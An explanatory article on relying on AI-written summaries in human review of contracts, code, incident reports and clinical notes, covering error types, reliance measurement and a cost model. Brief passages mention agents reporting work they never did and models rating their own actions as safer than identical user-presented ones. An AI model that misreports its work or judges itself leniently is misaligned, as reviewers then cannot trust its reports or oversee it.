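# AI Summaries and Explanations in Human Review: Speed, Errors and Reliance

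## What it means to review work through a summary

A reviewer examines a piece of work and then accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for correction. Many reviewers now start with a short AI-written summary of the work, and some read only that.

Suppose a purchasing manager has to sign or refuse a 60-page supply contract, and an AI system has summarized it in half a page. The summary lists a three-year term, a price that stays fixed for the first year, and liability limited to the fees paid. It takes a minute to read, while the contract's roughly 24,000 words take about two hours. The summary omits a clause on page 41 that renews the contract for another three years unless the buyer objects 120 days before the end.

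The contract is the source, meaning the full material under review. The missing clause is an omission, something in the source that matters to the decision but does not appear in the summary. If the summary mentioned renewal but wrongly gave the notice period as 60 days, that would be a misstatement, a claim that the source does not support. The manager can sign based on the summary alone, read all sixty pages anyway, or spot-check, which means comparing some of the summary's claims with the contract and trusting the rest. A spot-check would reveal no problem with this summary, because every claim in it is true.

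Review time became a pressing problem in 2025 and 2026 because AI tools increased the amount of work awaiting approval, especially in software, faster than organisations could add reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one software company where the load per reviewer doubled while the share of code changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

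### A decision and an understanding

Every review ends in a decision, which in software is usually whether to accept a pull request, a proposed code change with a written description. The reviewer's source is the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. In its published account of how its engineers review code, Google describes the main goal as getting another engineer to consent to the change. That engineer vouches that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. Google considers correctness a less important benefit of review than ensuring that a change will still make sense as the codebase grows, and it counts the spread of knowledge between engineers among the most underrated benefits.

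For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large company where AI tools are widely used. One interviewee called code review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and so hesitated to hand daily reviewing over to an agent. In the survey, 62% of developers agreed that review now feels less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. They split almost evenly, 43% to 38%, on whether review has become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the codebase.

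A reviewer can make the right decision without understanding what they approved. Suppose a manager signs a supply contract after reading only a half-page summary, and the terms turn out to be good. Six months later a delivery arrives late, and the manager doesn't know what remedy the contract provides. An experiment that scored only decisions would count this review as a complete success. How much the missing knowledge matters depends on what the reviewer has to do afterwards. Someone who approves an expense claim can forget it the same day, while an engineer who approves a change to a payment system may have to repair it at night.

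In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 participants wrote one short Java program unaided and another with the help of an AI chat. The experimenters then planted small errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, people finished the search 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Oertel and colleagues use the term cognitive debt for cases where a person understands a system less well than some task on it requires. The gap appeared within one sitting, but the result carries over to review only by analogy, because the participants were producing code, each program was a single method, and many of the participants were students.

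### Kinds of summary

Much of the vocabulary goes back to research on automatic summarization from the 1990s. In *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation*, a report on a US government test of such systems, Mani, House and colleagues (1999) distinguish summaries by purpose. An indicative summary tells readers what the source is about so they can decide whether to read it, while an informative summary replaces the source. The manager's half page could be either, and it isn't labeled. It is good enough for recognizing a supply contract with an unusual liability limit and sending it to the legal department, but it is a much weaker basis for signing the contract.

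Summaries can also be extracts, which copy passages from the source, or abstracts, which are new text. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) describes extracts as inherently faithful but prone to repetition and poor coherence, and abstracts as more flexible and concise but prone to invention. One of its examples is a news story about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda, who planned to walk untethered on top of a moving 400-foot observation wheel. The extract copies its sentences from the story but omits that he would be untethered this time, which is the point of the story and which the abstract includes. An extract therefore protects the reader from invented sentences but does little to prevent omissions. A third summary of the same story, used as the reference for scoring the others, says that Wallenda's great-grandfather died in 1978. The date may well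 be right, but it does not appear in the article as the survey prints it. That makes it a misstatement under the definition above, which depends on whether the source supports a claim, not on whether the claim is true.

A generic summary is written for any reader, while a question-specific summary, which researchers also call topic-related or query-focused, answers a particular reader's question. If the manager had asked on what terms the company could leave the contract, the summary would very probably have covered page 41. But a question-specific summary covers only what somebody thought to ask.

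The compression ratio is the length of the summary divided by the length of the source. Half a page summarizing sixty pages has a ratio of 1/120, or about 0.8%. The same half page would be 8% of a long newspaper article of 2,500 words, so results on short texts may not hold for contracts. Some papers use the inverse, so a higher number means a shorter summary relative to its source. *AugAbEx* (2025), a paper on summarizing legal documents, divides source length by summary length, which would make the manager's ratio 120.

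Three other kinds of AI output often sit next to a summary, and readers easily run them together.

- An explanation gives reasons for an AI's answer. If the system had recommended signing, the sentences about why would be an explanation.
- A highlight marks a passage in the source itself, like a yellow bar beside the renewal clause, and the reader still reads the contract's own words. Usage varies here too: *Advancements in Natural Language Processing for Automatic Text Summarization* (2025) applies the word to a condensed summary in bullet points.
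- A critique lists possible flaws in the work, for instance that page 41 may bind the buyer for three more years. Mani and colleagues treat this as one more function of a summary, the evaluative one, but a reviewer uses it differently, as a list of places to look.

People use AI in several ways at once when they review. Of the 996 developers Newman and colleagues asked about using AI in review, 79% used it to understand a pull request and guide their reading, 46% had it generate comments and posted a selection, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a change to review first.

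### Measuring a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can pass bad work or reject good work. Suppose two reviewers each examine the same 100 contracts, of which 20 have a serious fault.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty contracts rejected | 12 | 15 |
| Faulty contracts passed | 8 | 5 |
| Sound contracts rejected | 4 | 10 |
| Sound contracts passed | 76 | 70 |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 88% | 85% |
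| Precision | 12/16 = 0.75 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Recall | 12/20 = 0.60 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| F-score | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of rejected contracts that really were faulty. Recall is the share of faulty contracts that the reviewer rejected. The F-score combines them as their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. If 20 of 100 contracts have faults, a reviewer who passes all 100 unread is right 80% of the time but has a recall of zero. Researchers therefore seldom rely on the share of right decisions when faults are rare.

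Reviewers with the same F-score can make different errors. A and B have the same F-score, but A let through eight bad contracts, while B let through five and needlessly rejected six more good ones than A did. If a bad contract costs a hundred times as much as a second look at a good one, B is much the better reviewer. So when a study reports that summaries left the F-score unchanged, readers should still check whether recall changed. The meaning of recall also depends on the target. In the SUMMAC test, the target was a document relevant to an analyst's topic, so low recall meant that analysts had overlooked relevant documents. All these measures require someone to know the right answers, which is why so many experiments use errors that the researchers planted.

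When people work with an AI system, researchers also want to know whether they rely on it appropriately. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers hope for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. A reviewer can overrely on a summary just by assuming it is complete when it isn't.

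Counting these cases is harder than defining them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main methods, each used in ten studies. The older method looks at the final decision and counts it as overreliance if the person agreed with the AI when it was wrong. This doesn't distinguish people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. The newer method compares the final decision with one the person made before seeing the AI's advice. It measures how often people who started out wrong accepted correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite bad advice.

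The newer method is fairer, but it requires people to make a decision before they see the advice, and a manager who starts with the half-page summary has not done that. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people decided first and saw the advice afterwards. Four experiments, including some that used both arrangements, gave the advice from the start. Most measurements of reliance therefore come from situations unlike reading a summary first.

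### Who wrote the summary

The half-page summary could have come from the supplier who wrote the contract, from an AI system that summarized its own draft of the contract, or from the buyer's legal department, using a system that had no part in the drafting. Even if the text were identical in all three cases, the manager would have reason to read it differently depending on its source.

The author of a piece of work knows what it is meant to do and usually wants it approved. In software, it is no longer safe to assume that the author has this knowledge. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of developers reported more cases than before AI-assisted coding in which an author could not explain or justify a change, while 26% reported fewer. The summary can also be written partly by AI. Microsoft's training page *What GitHub Copilot adds to the review process* recommends letting Copilot, an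 AI coding assistant, draft the description of a pull request for the human author to edit.

When an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, changes code, it commonly writes the description of the change too. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) compares five coding agents and reports that OpenAI's Codex often structures its descriptions with headers and lists, while the other four make little use of either, which makes their descriptions harder to read. An agent has an advantage in summarizing its own work because it has access to the trace, the record of its steps, tool calls and results. However, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models tend to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own than when a user presents the same action.

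An independent AI is one that took no part in the work. GitHub Copilot's code review feature can play this role. According to GitHub's documentation, its reviews by default only add comments and do not count toward the approvals a change needs, though a team can configure it to approve. The documentation also explains how to pass these comments to a Copilot agent that makes the changes, so the reviewer and the AI making the changes may both be called Copilot.

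It is unclear how different the two systems must be. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, and had AI reviewers look for them. The model that had written the material scored little better in a fresh session than in the original one (F-scores of 28.6% and 27.1%), and the difference could be chance. This fits poorly with the result of Khullar and colleagues, although their models rated single actions and Song's looked for errors. One fresh-session review by the original model plus one review by an outside model caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come more from the outside model's ability than from its independence.

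## The argument that summaries speed up review

A purchasing manager who reads a half-page summary instead of a sixty-page document saves close to two hours. The claim that the manager has reviewed the document faster, and not just reviewed less of it, depends on five premises.

1. Reading the source takes most of a reviewer's time.
2. The summary keeps what the decision turns on.
3. When the summary omits or misstates something important, the reviewer notices, or can check cheaply.
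4. Having the summary does not worsen the reviewer's own judgement.
5. The saving survives when summaries are stacked, so that a reviewer reads a summary of other summaries.

How much time a summary can save depends on premise 1, and what the reviewer loses in exchange depends on the other premises. A failure of premise 2 or premise 3 alone need not do harm, because a missing clause matters only if the reviewer also fails to notice that it is missing. Both fail in the contract example, because nothing in the half page prompts the manager to look for the renewal clause. Premise 4 can fail even when a summary is complete and accurate, if people who have already read a confident account look at the source less critically than they otherwise would. Premise 5 concerns anyone who supervises many agents at once. If an AI system condenses forty agents' reports into one page, that page cannot restore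 what the separate reports left out.

Premise 1 sounds like the safest of the five. It is close to true of contracts and much less true of code.

### How fast people read

In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most read between 175 and 300. Psychologists had long quoted 300 as the typical speed, and people have used it to estimate how long contracts take to read. The manager's 24,000 words would take 101 minutes at the average speed and between 80 and 137 minutes for most adults.

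Review is probably slower than this. Brysbaert left out studies in which people proofread a text or studied it to retrieve facts, and reviewers do some of both. The participants were also mostly university students. In one study, students read 248 words per minute and a community sample read 218.

The reading researcher Ronald Carver, whose work Brysbaert discusses, proposed a different speed for each purpose: 138 words per minute for memorizing, 200 for learning a text well enough to pass a multiple-choice test, 300 for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning for particular words. At the learning speed, the contract takes two hours. Brysbaert found no evidence for distinct speeds except the difference between reading and scanning, so the values in between are only rough guides. Scanning still matters here because it is an alternative to the summary. A manager who knew to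 look for renewal terms could scan all sixty pages in about 37 minutes at Carver's rate and would find them on page 41.

For a long document that somebody would otherwise read from start to finish, then, premise 1 holds.

### What takes the time in code review

A reviewer of code also has to work out what a change is for and what else it affects. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Their interview guide contained no question about understanding the change, yet many interviewees named this as their main difficulty. Interviewees also complained about scheduling and lack of time, but Bacchelli and Bird could always trace those complaints to understanding. One tester told them that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing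 time".

That is one person's estimate, and Bacchelli and Bird did not time reading and thinking separately, but the survey makes it plausible. In it, 91% of the programmers said that files they don't know take longer to review, and one explained that reviewing even a small change to unfamiliar code often means reading far more code than the change contains. A summary of the diff doesn't shorten that extra reading unless it also explains the surrounding code.

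Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own queues. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer began by building context. Reviewers used the title and description in 21 reviews and the issue tracker in 11, and they had to look up other pull requests in a fifth of the sessions. They mostly read small changes straight through, but broke larger ones into pieces or ordered the files by difficulty. One reviewer, who knew the project well enough to comment without pausing, said that a completely new kind of change could still take an hour to figure out.

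The same code can also take different amounts of time to review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files in which some passages were labelled as AI-generated. People had written all the code, and the experimenters rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one. Reviewers' eyes rested longer on labelled passages, by up to 60% for more complex code. The jumps between resting points, which get shorter as people inspect more closely, hardly changed. Since the code was identical, its length cannot explain the extra time. The label also displayed the prompt that supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt.

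Suppose a review takes 60 minutes, with 20 spent reading and 40 spent working things out. If a summary replaces only the reading, but takes 5 minutes to read and 15 to check, the review still takes 60 minutes.

A summary could also save time by telling reviewers what they would otherwise have to work out. The engineer Addy Osmani, who maintains several open-source projects, makes this case in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). Coding agents weigh alternatives as they work, but the tools usually discard that reasoning once the diff exists, and the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose of the change. Osmani wants the agent to attach a log of what it was trying to do and what it ruled out. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees likewise valued descriptions that gave the reason for a change, though some complained of authors who described one change and made several. But a diff shows what changed and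 seldom why, so it does least to confirm the part of the summary that saves a code reviewer the most time.

### A break-even calculation

Whether a saving is worth having depends on what it costs in missed flaws, and a simple model puts the two side by side:

Time saved = F − S − C

Expected loss = b × m × L

A summary is worth using when the time it saves, F − S − C, is worth more than the expected loss from the additional missed flaws, b × m × L. Here F is the time a full reading takes, S is the time to read the summary, and C is the time spent checking it. In the expected loss, b is the share of items with a serious flaw, m is the added chance that a reviewer working from the summary misses such a flaw, and L is the loss from each miss.

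Suppose a full reading takes 60 minutes, which covers about 14,000 words at Brysbaert's average reading speed. If the summary takes 5 minutes to read and 15 to check, the reviewer saves 40 minutes, worth about $67 at $100 an hour. Suppose also that 2% of items have a serious flaw, and that the summary raises the chance of missing one from 20% to 30%. Reviewers then miss one extra flaw in every 500 reviews, on average. Those 500 reviews save 333 hours, or about $33,000, so the summaries lose money if one missed flaw costs more than that.

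| Change to the example | Time saved per review | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 min | $33,000 |
| Summary takes 1 minute to read | 44 min | $37,000 |
| Checking takes 30 minutes | 25 min | $21,000 |
| Full reading takes 30 minutes | 10 min | $8,300 |
| Full reading takes 2 hours | 100 min | $83,000 |
| Reviewer's time costs $200 an hour | 40 min | $67,000 |
| 0.2% of items have a serious flaw | 40 min | $333,000 |
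| 20% of items have a serious flaw | 40 min | $3,300 |
| Added chance of a miss is 1 point | 40 min | $333,000 |
| Added chance of a miss is 50 points | 40 min | $6,700 |

Shortening the summary would barely change the break-even point. Even a summary that took no time to read or check would raise it only to $50,000, because nobody can save more than the 60 minutes. The effects of the flaw rate and the added chance of a miss, m, have no such limit, and an organisation could easily misjudge either by a factor of ten. The cost of a miss, L, varies more than anything else in the model, from a few dollars on an expense claim to millions on a payment system, but a reviewer usually has some idea of it beforehand. Hardly anyone knows m for their own work, and it can be negative. If a summary points a tired reader to a clause they would have skimmed past, the reader saves time and catches more flaws,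 so the summary is worth using at any L.

Checking time and m depend on each other. Dropping the 15-minute check saves another $25 per review. If that raises m from 10 points to 20, the check is worth keeping when a miss costs more than $12,500, because the extra expected loss then exceeds $25.

The result also depends on what the reviewer would do without a summary. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found that even expert reviewers did not always aim for a complete understanding. Some looked only at certain aspects or sections of a change, and some looked at it superficially and relied on the tests or on other reviewers. A summary saves these reviewers little time, but it also replaces a smaller amount of careful reading. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of code changes got no review at all. In such cases, reading a summary adds a few minutes and can only help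 catch flaws, provided that nobody later treats it as a full review.

Some companies have measured what happens when nobody reviews a change at all. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company merged 671 pull requests without human review after an automatic classifier rated them low-risk, and had to revert none of them. It reverted 2 of 513 low-risk pull requests that people had reviewed. The 95% confidence interval for the unreviewed group's revert rate extends to 0.6%. Even at that rate, and even if a reviewer would have caught every bad change, skipping a ten-minute review would save money unless a bad change cost more than about $2,800. The result applies only to changes already sorted as safe, and reverts reflect only the flaws that somebody noticed. Human review also didn't prevent the one rollback that followed an incident.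 The classifier had rated that change high-risk, and a person had approved it.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), about the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, adds the hours people spend reviewing code to the hours they spend repairing what bad code breaks. The team tracks human approvals, comments and waiting time per pull request, and treats a rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that it has only moved work from review to repair. From June to September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have handled 20% more reverts in total, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean less repair work. The figures also don't show which measure helped, since the team uses automated tests, several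 AI reviews, staged releases and quick rollback together. Quick rollback makes lighter review easier to justify, because a mistake that somebody can undo in minutes does less harm.

### Sorting the queue or shrinking it

Osmani's own use of AI in review does not depend on premise 1. On projects that receive more pull requests in a day than one person could read carefully in an evening, Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort a batch into changes that look safe, need more work or carry high risk. Osmani then spends a few minutes confirming each safe-looking change and reads the high-risk ones carefully, and calls the result "a different shape of hour" rather than a faster version of the old one. The sorting serves as an indicative summary, and the time it frees goes to the changes where L is highest.

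Osmani's general rule is to review a change more carefully when a mistake in it would do more harm. A configuration change gets an automatic style check and a glance. A change to a payment system gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and review by a person who owns that system. The rule is weakest when a dangerous change is mistaken for a safe one, because the reviewer then spends only a few minutes on it and is far less likely to catch its flaw than with a careful reading.

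Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, would rather have fewer changes reach a reviewer. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), Laycock asks why teams wait until the code is finished to discuss whether it was the right thing to build. Laycock argues that teams should compare solutions before implementing one, and that junior engineers should learn by working beside senior ones. Automated checks can handle formatting and known security problems, so people would review only major architectural changes, sensitive security boundaries, unfamiliar parts of critical systems, and anything the team feels unsure about. Laycock objects to AI reviewers that just speed up the old process, calling this "automating the ceremony". The programmer Simon Willison also wrote in August 2026 that looking over every line was never the most effective way to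 validate a change.

Laycock was answering Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developer productivity. In *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), Houck worries that teams will lose the shared knowledge they get from review if it is automated. Houck wants AI to take over routine checks so that people can concentrate on judgement. The main example is a system at Meta that automatically reviews low- and medium-risk changes and sends riskier ones to people. The changes it handles are reverted about a third as often as the rest, though much of that gap must come from giving it the safer changes. Laycock shares the worry about lost understanding but doubts that mandatory pull requests do much to prevent it.

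Observations by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues give Laycock some support. Reviewers who had agreed on a solution with the author beforehand said their reviews went more smoothly, and in two reviews the reviewer already knew enough to skip building context. But agreeing in advance also takes time. When two engineers pair on a task, both spend time on it, and a fair comparison would count that time as well as the reviewing time saved.

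Summaries serve a different purpose in each approach. Osmani needs them to sort a long queue, and a rough summary is good enough if it identifies the dangerous changes. Under Laycock's policy, routine changes no longer reach a reviewer, so reviewers see only the changes where a miss costs most. If a miss costs $1 million and the other numbers are the same as in the example, reading the summary instead of the source saves $67 but adds an expected loss of $2,000. To break even, reading the summary could raise the chance of missing a flaw by at most a third of a percentage point. An experiment would need several hundred thousand reviews of flawed items to reliably detect an effect that small if reviewers normally miss one flaw in five.

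## What summaries leave out and get wrong

How much a summary raises the chance of missing a flaw depends first on how its content differs from the source. A short invented incident report illustrates the main differences. A factory's safety officer has to decide whether boiler 2 may go back into service, and this is the whole report:

> On 3 March the relief valve on boiler 2 failed to open at 8 bar, and the operator shut the boiler down by hand. No one was hurt. The valve was eleven months old and had corroded inside, which probably made it stick. A technician fitted a new valve from the same batch and tested it once at 8 bar, and it opened. The boiler then ran on trial for two days without a fault.

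The officer should refuse, because the new valve came "from the same batch". Relief valves normally last for years. If one corroded in eleven months, the whole batch may have a defect, and a single test of a new valve can't show whether it will corrode too.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | Sentence in a summary | What the report supports |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "A technician replaced the faulty valve, and the new one passed its test." | All of this, but the new valve also came from the same batch |
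| Invented content | "The technician also checked the valves on the other boilers." | Nothing about other boilers |
| Overgeneralized claim | "Replacement valves open reliably at 8 bar." | One valve opened in one test |
| Lost qualification | "Corrosion made the valve stick." | Corrosion probably made it stick |
| Changed emphasis | "Boiler 2 ran for two days without a fault, and its new valve, from the same batch as the one that stuck, opened at 8 bar." | All of this, but the decisive fact sits in an aside |

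Invented content, overgeneralized claims and lost qualifications are misstatements, because the report does not support them. Dropping the single word "probably" turns a guess into a finding. Changed emphasis can mislead without any misstatement or omission. The sentence in the table is true and includes the decisive fact, but a reader in a hurry would conclude that the boiler works.

Real summaries contain similar errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from medical consultations. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe filled in "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another note recorded a heart test as done when the clinician had yet to arrange it. A third put a warning to seek urgent help for sudden weight gain among the routine booking instructions. Such errors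 also occur in software, where a description of a code change may not match the diff, or an agent may report work it never did.

### Why omissions are harder to find

The officer can refute "Corrosion made the valve stick" by finding the report's sentence about corrosion, which contains the word "probably". The invented check of the other boilers takes longer to refute because no passage contradicts it, so the officer has to look through the report for support. But the officer at least knows what to look for. To find an omission, the officer has to read the whole report and judge which facts matter to the decision, which is more than a spot-check involves.

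Finding what a summary left out of a hospital record takes a long search. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 hospital stays, which averaged about 580 sentences of notes each. They count a sentence in the record as an omission if it belongs in the summary but the summary does not cover it. To narrow the search, they trained a model on clinicians' past summaries to predict which sentences a clinician would include. A second model then checks only the 100 highest-ranked sentences against the new summary.

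AI checkers also detect omissions less reliably than misstatements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for a single error in one note. Eight versions of the judge assessed each note against the transcript of the consultation. When the error was added or altered content, the flawed note received the worse score in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the figure was 50–63%, where 50% is chance. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict and also had to consider whether anything was missing flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

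It worked better to split the task into two steps, one to list the facts in the transcript and one to check each fact against the note. The system then flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and under 3% of the complete ones, so it still missed three-quarters of the incomplete notes. The eight judges ran without extended reasoning, to match the budgets of real deployments, so the results may understate what AI checkers can do.

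People may not share this weakness. The same paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the other errors. They may have caught omissions about as often as other errors because they already knew what a good reply should contain. A safety officer would need similar knowledge to notice that the boiler summary doesn't explain where the new valve came from.

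### The collision argument

Someone who reads only the summary can't avoid some errors. Suppose a second report is identical to the boiler report except that the new valve came from a different manufacturer. The officer should refuse the boiler report and approve the second one. But an AI system could easily write the same summary for both: "A technician replaced the faulty valve, and the new one passed its test." An officer who reads only this summary has no basis for treating the two reports differently, so one of the verdicts will be wrong.

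Guessing does not help, because if the officer approves with probability *p* after reading this summary, the chance of being right is *p* for B and 1 − *p* for A, which always add up to 1. Suppose that 5% of the reports that lead to this summary are like A. The most accurate policy is then to approve every time, which is right in 95% of cases but lets through every dangerous boiler among them. In general, a reviewer who relies on a summary alone has an error rate at least as high as the share of sources producing that summary for which the less common verdict is correct.

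Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, turn a similar idea into a test for omissions. They change one fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds", and measure how much the likelihood of the unchanged summary drops under a language model. If the summary contains the fact, its likelihood should fall sharply. If the likelihood hardly moves, the summary fits both sources about equally well and so probably doesn't convey that fact.

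The test was tried on 80 pairs of summaries, where one of each pair covered a chosen fact and the other omitted it. It ranked a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it 76–83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that only compared the summary with the fact. But harmless rewording of the source also changed the likelihoods, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 59–62%. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, which is already much of the work of finding an omission.

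Compression alone does not cause harmful collisions. A one-word summary, "refuse" or "approve", would be enough for the officer if it were always right, but the summarizer would then have done the whole review.

An obvious solution is to ask for a summary that answers the reviewer's question. If the officer asks whether the new valve could fail in the same way as the old one, a competent summary will mention the batch for A and the other manufacturer for B, so the two summaries will differ. In many reviews, such questions are known in advance. A purchasing manager, for example, can ask how the buyer can get out of each contract.

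There is some evidence that a poor fit between summary and reader causes omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that used one fixed prompt for both emergency and primary care physicians. They think the shared prompt probably contributed to the omissions physicians reported, because the two groups look for different things in a record.

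The reply works less well when the reviewer does not know what to ask. An officer who has not read the report would probably ask whether anyone was hurt (no), what caused the failure (probably corrosion) and whether the new valve works (yes). Only someone who knows that the valve corroded within a year would think to ask about the batch. An open question such as "Is there any reason to refuse?" covers the batch in principle, but it leaves the AI system to work out what counts as a reason.

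So question-specific summaries avoid most collisions in routine work, where earlier failures have shown which questions to ask, but they help least with new kinds of flaws. At this factory, the question about batches would be added to the list after the second valve had stuck.

### How often summaries go wrong

Summaries of science often overgeneralize. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. The study looked for three changes: claims about a quantity or a specific group turned into claims about a whole category, past-tense results put in the present tense, and findings turned into recommendations. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of a diabetes drug improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type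 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

When simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a broader conclusion in 14% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and LLaMA 3.3 in 71%. Many of these changes are mild, since the count includes changing "was associated" to "is associated". But expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of overgeneralization. The share of summaries with a new overgeneralization rose from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek but fell from 14% to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

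AI answers about the news also have a high error rate. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing, such as a missing or irrelevant link, was the most common problem (31% of answers), but it matters less to a reviewer who already has the source. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and missing context, the category closest to omission, in 14%.

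In one answer, Perplexity changed a statement that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet". The assistants were all answering specific questions, so asking a specific question does not prevent misstatements. They also had to find their own sources, so some of the errors came from outdated articles rather than from summarizing. The share of BBC-rated answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

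For the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), the journalist Hilke Schellmann and a research team asked four AI tools to summarize local government meetings in about 200 and about 500 words, running each prompt five times. All the tools except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than people on the short summaries, with more facts and almost no invented content. The long AI summaries contained only about half of the facts in the long human ones, and more invented content. A person needed three to four hours for each summary, and the tools needed about a minute. For the short summaries, a plain request produced more accurate results than a prompt listing six questions, such as who spoke and which items passed. This is weak evidence against relying on questions to fix a summary.

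Newer models still trail human writers on content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models with human summaries from five collections, including news, science and European law. Human raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66–90% of cases. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. The ratings measure relative quality, not how many summaries contain a serious error.

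Studies of medical summaries do count errors, including omissions. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. The tool used the original 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only a few notes at once, which probably caused some of the omissions. In the *OmitEHR* study, two clinicians reviewed ten suspected omissions, each a sentence, for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 5.6 of the ten were clinically meaningful according to at least one clinician. The true number of omissions per summary could be higher, because the clinicians reviewed only ten sentences, or lower, because several sentences can report the same fact.

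Omissions made up a smaller share of errors in the audit of AI scribes. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three products, mostly in August 2026, and had an AI model search the 565 resulting notes for errors. That model and a second one from another developer then tried to refute each suspected error rated important in the search, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31% of the notes, and omissions made up 23% of the surviving errors. In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54–86% of errors.

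How strictly the reviewers judge can explain differences of that size. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. The 31% may also be too low. Two clinicians checked samples containing both confirmed errors and suspected errors that the AI models had rejected but still rated important. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones to be real. In a separate check of ten rejected omissions, one of the clinicians gave a verdict on eight and agreed with the models on all eight.

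Human raters can also be lenient. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined summaries that human raters had labeled faithful but in which five AI models had all found an unsupported sentence. An annotator reread 78 of those sentences and agreed with the AI models on 61 of them. The raters' labels seem to reflect whether most of a summary was right, so error rates based on them will tend to be too low.

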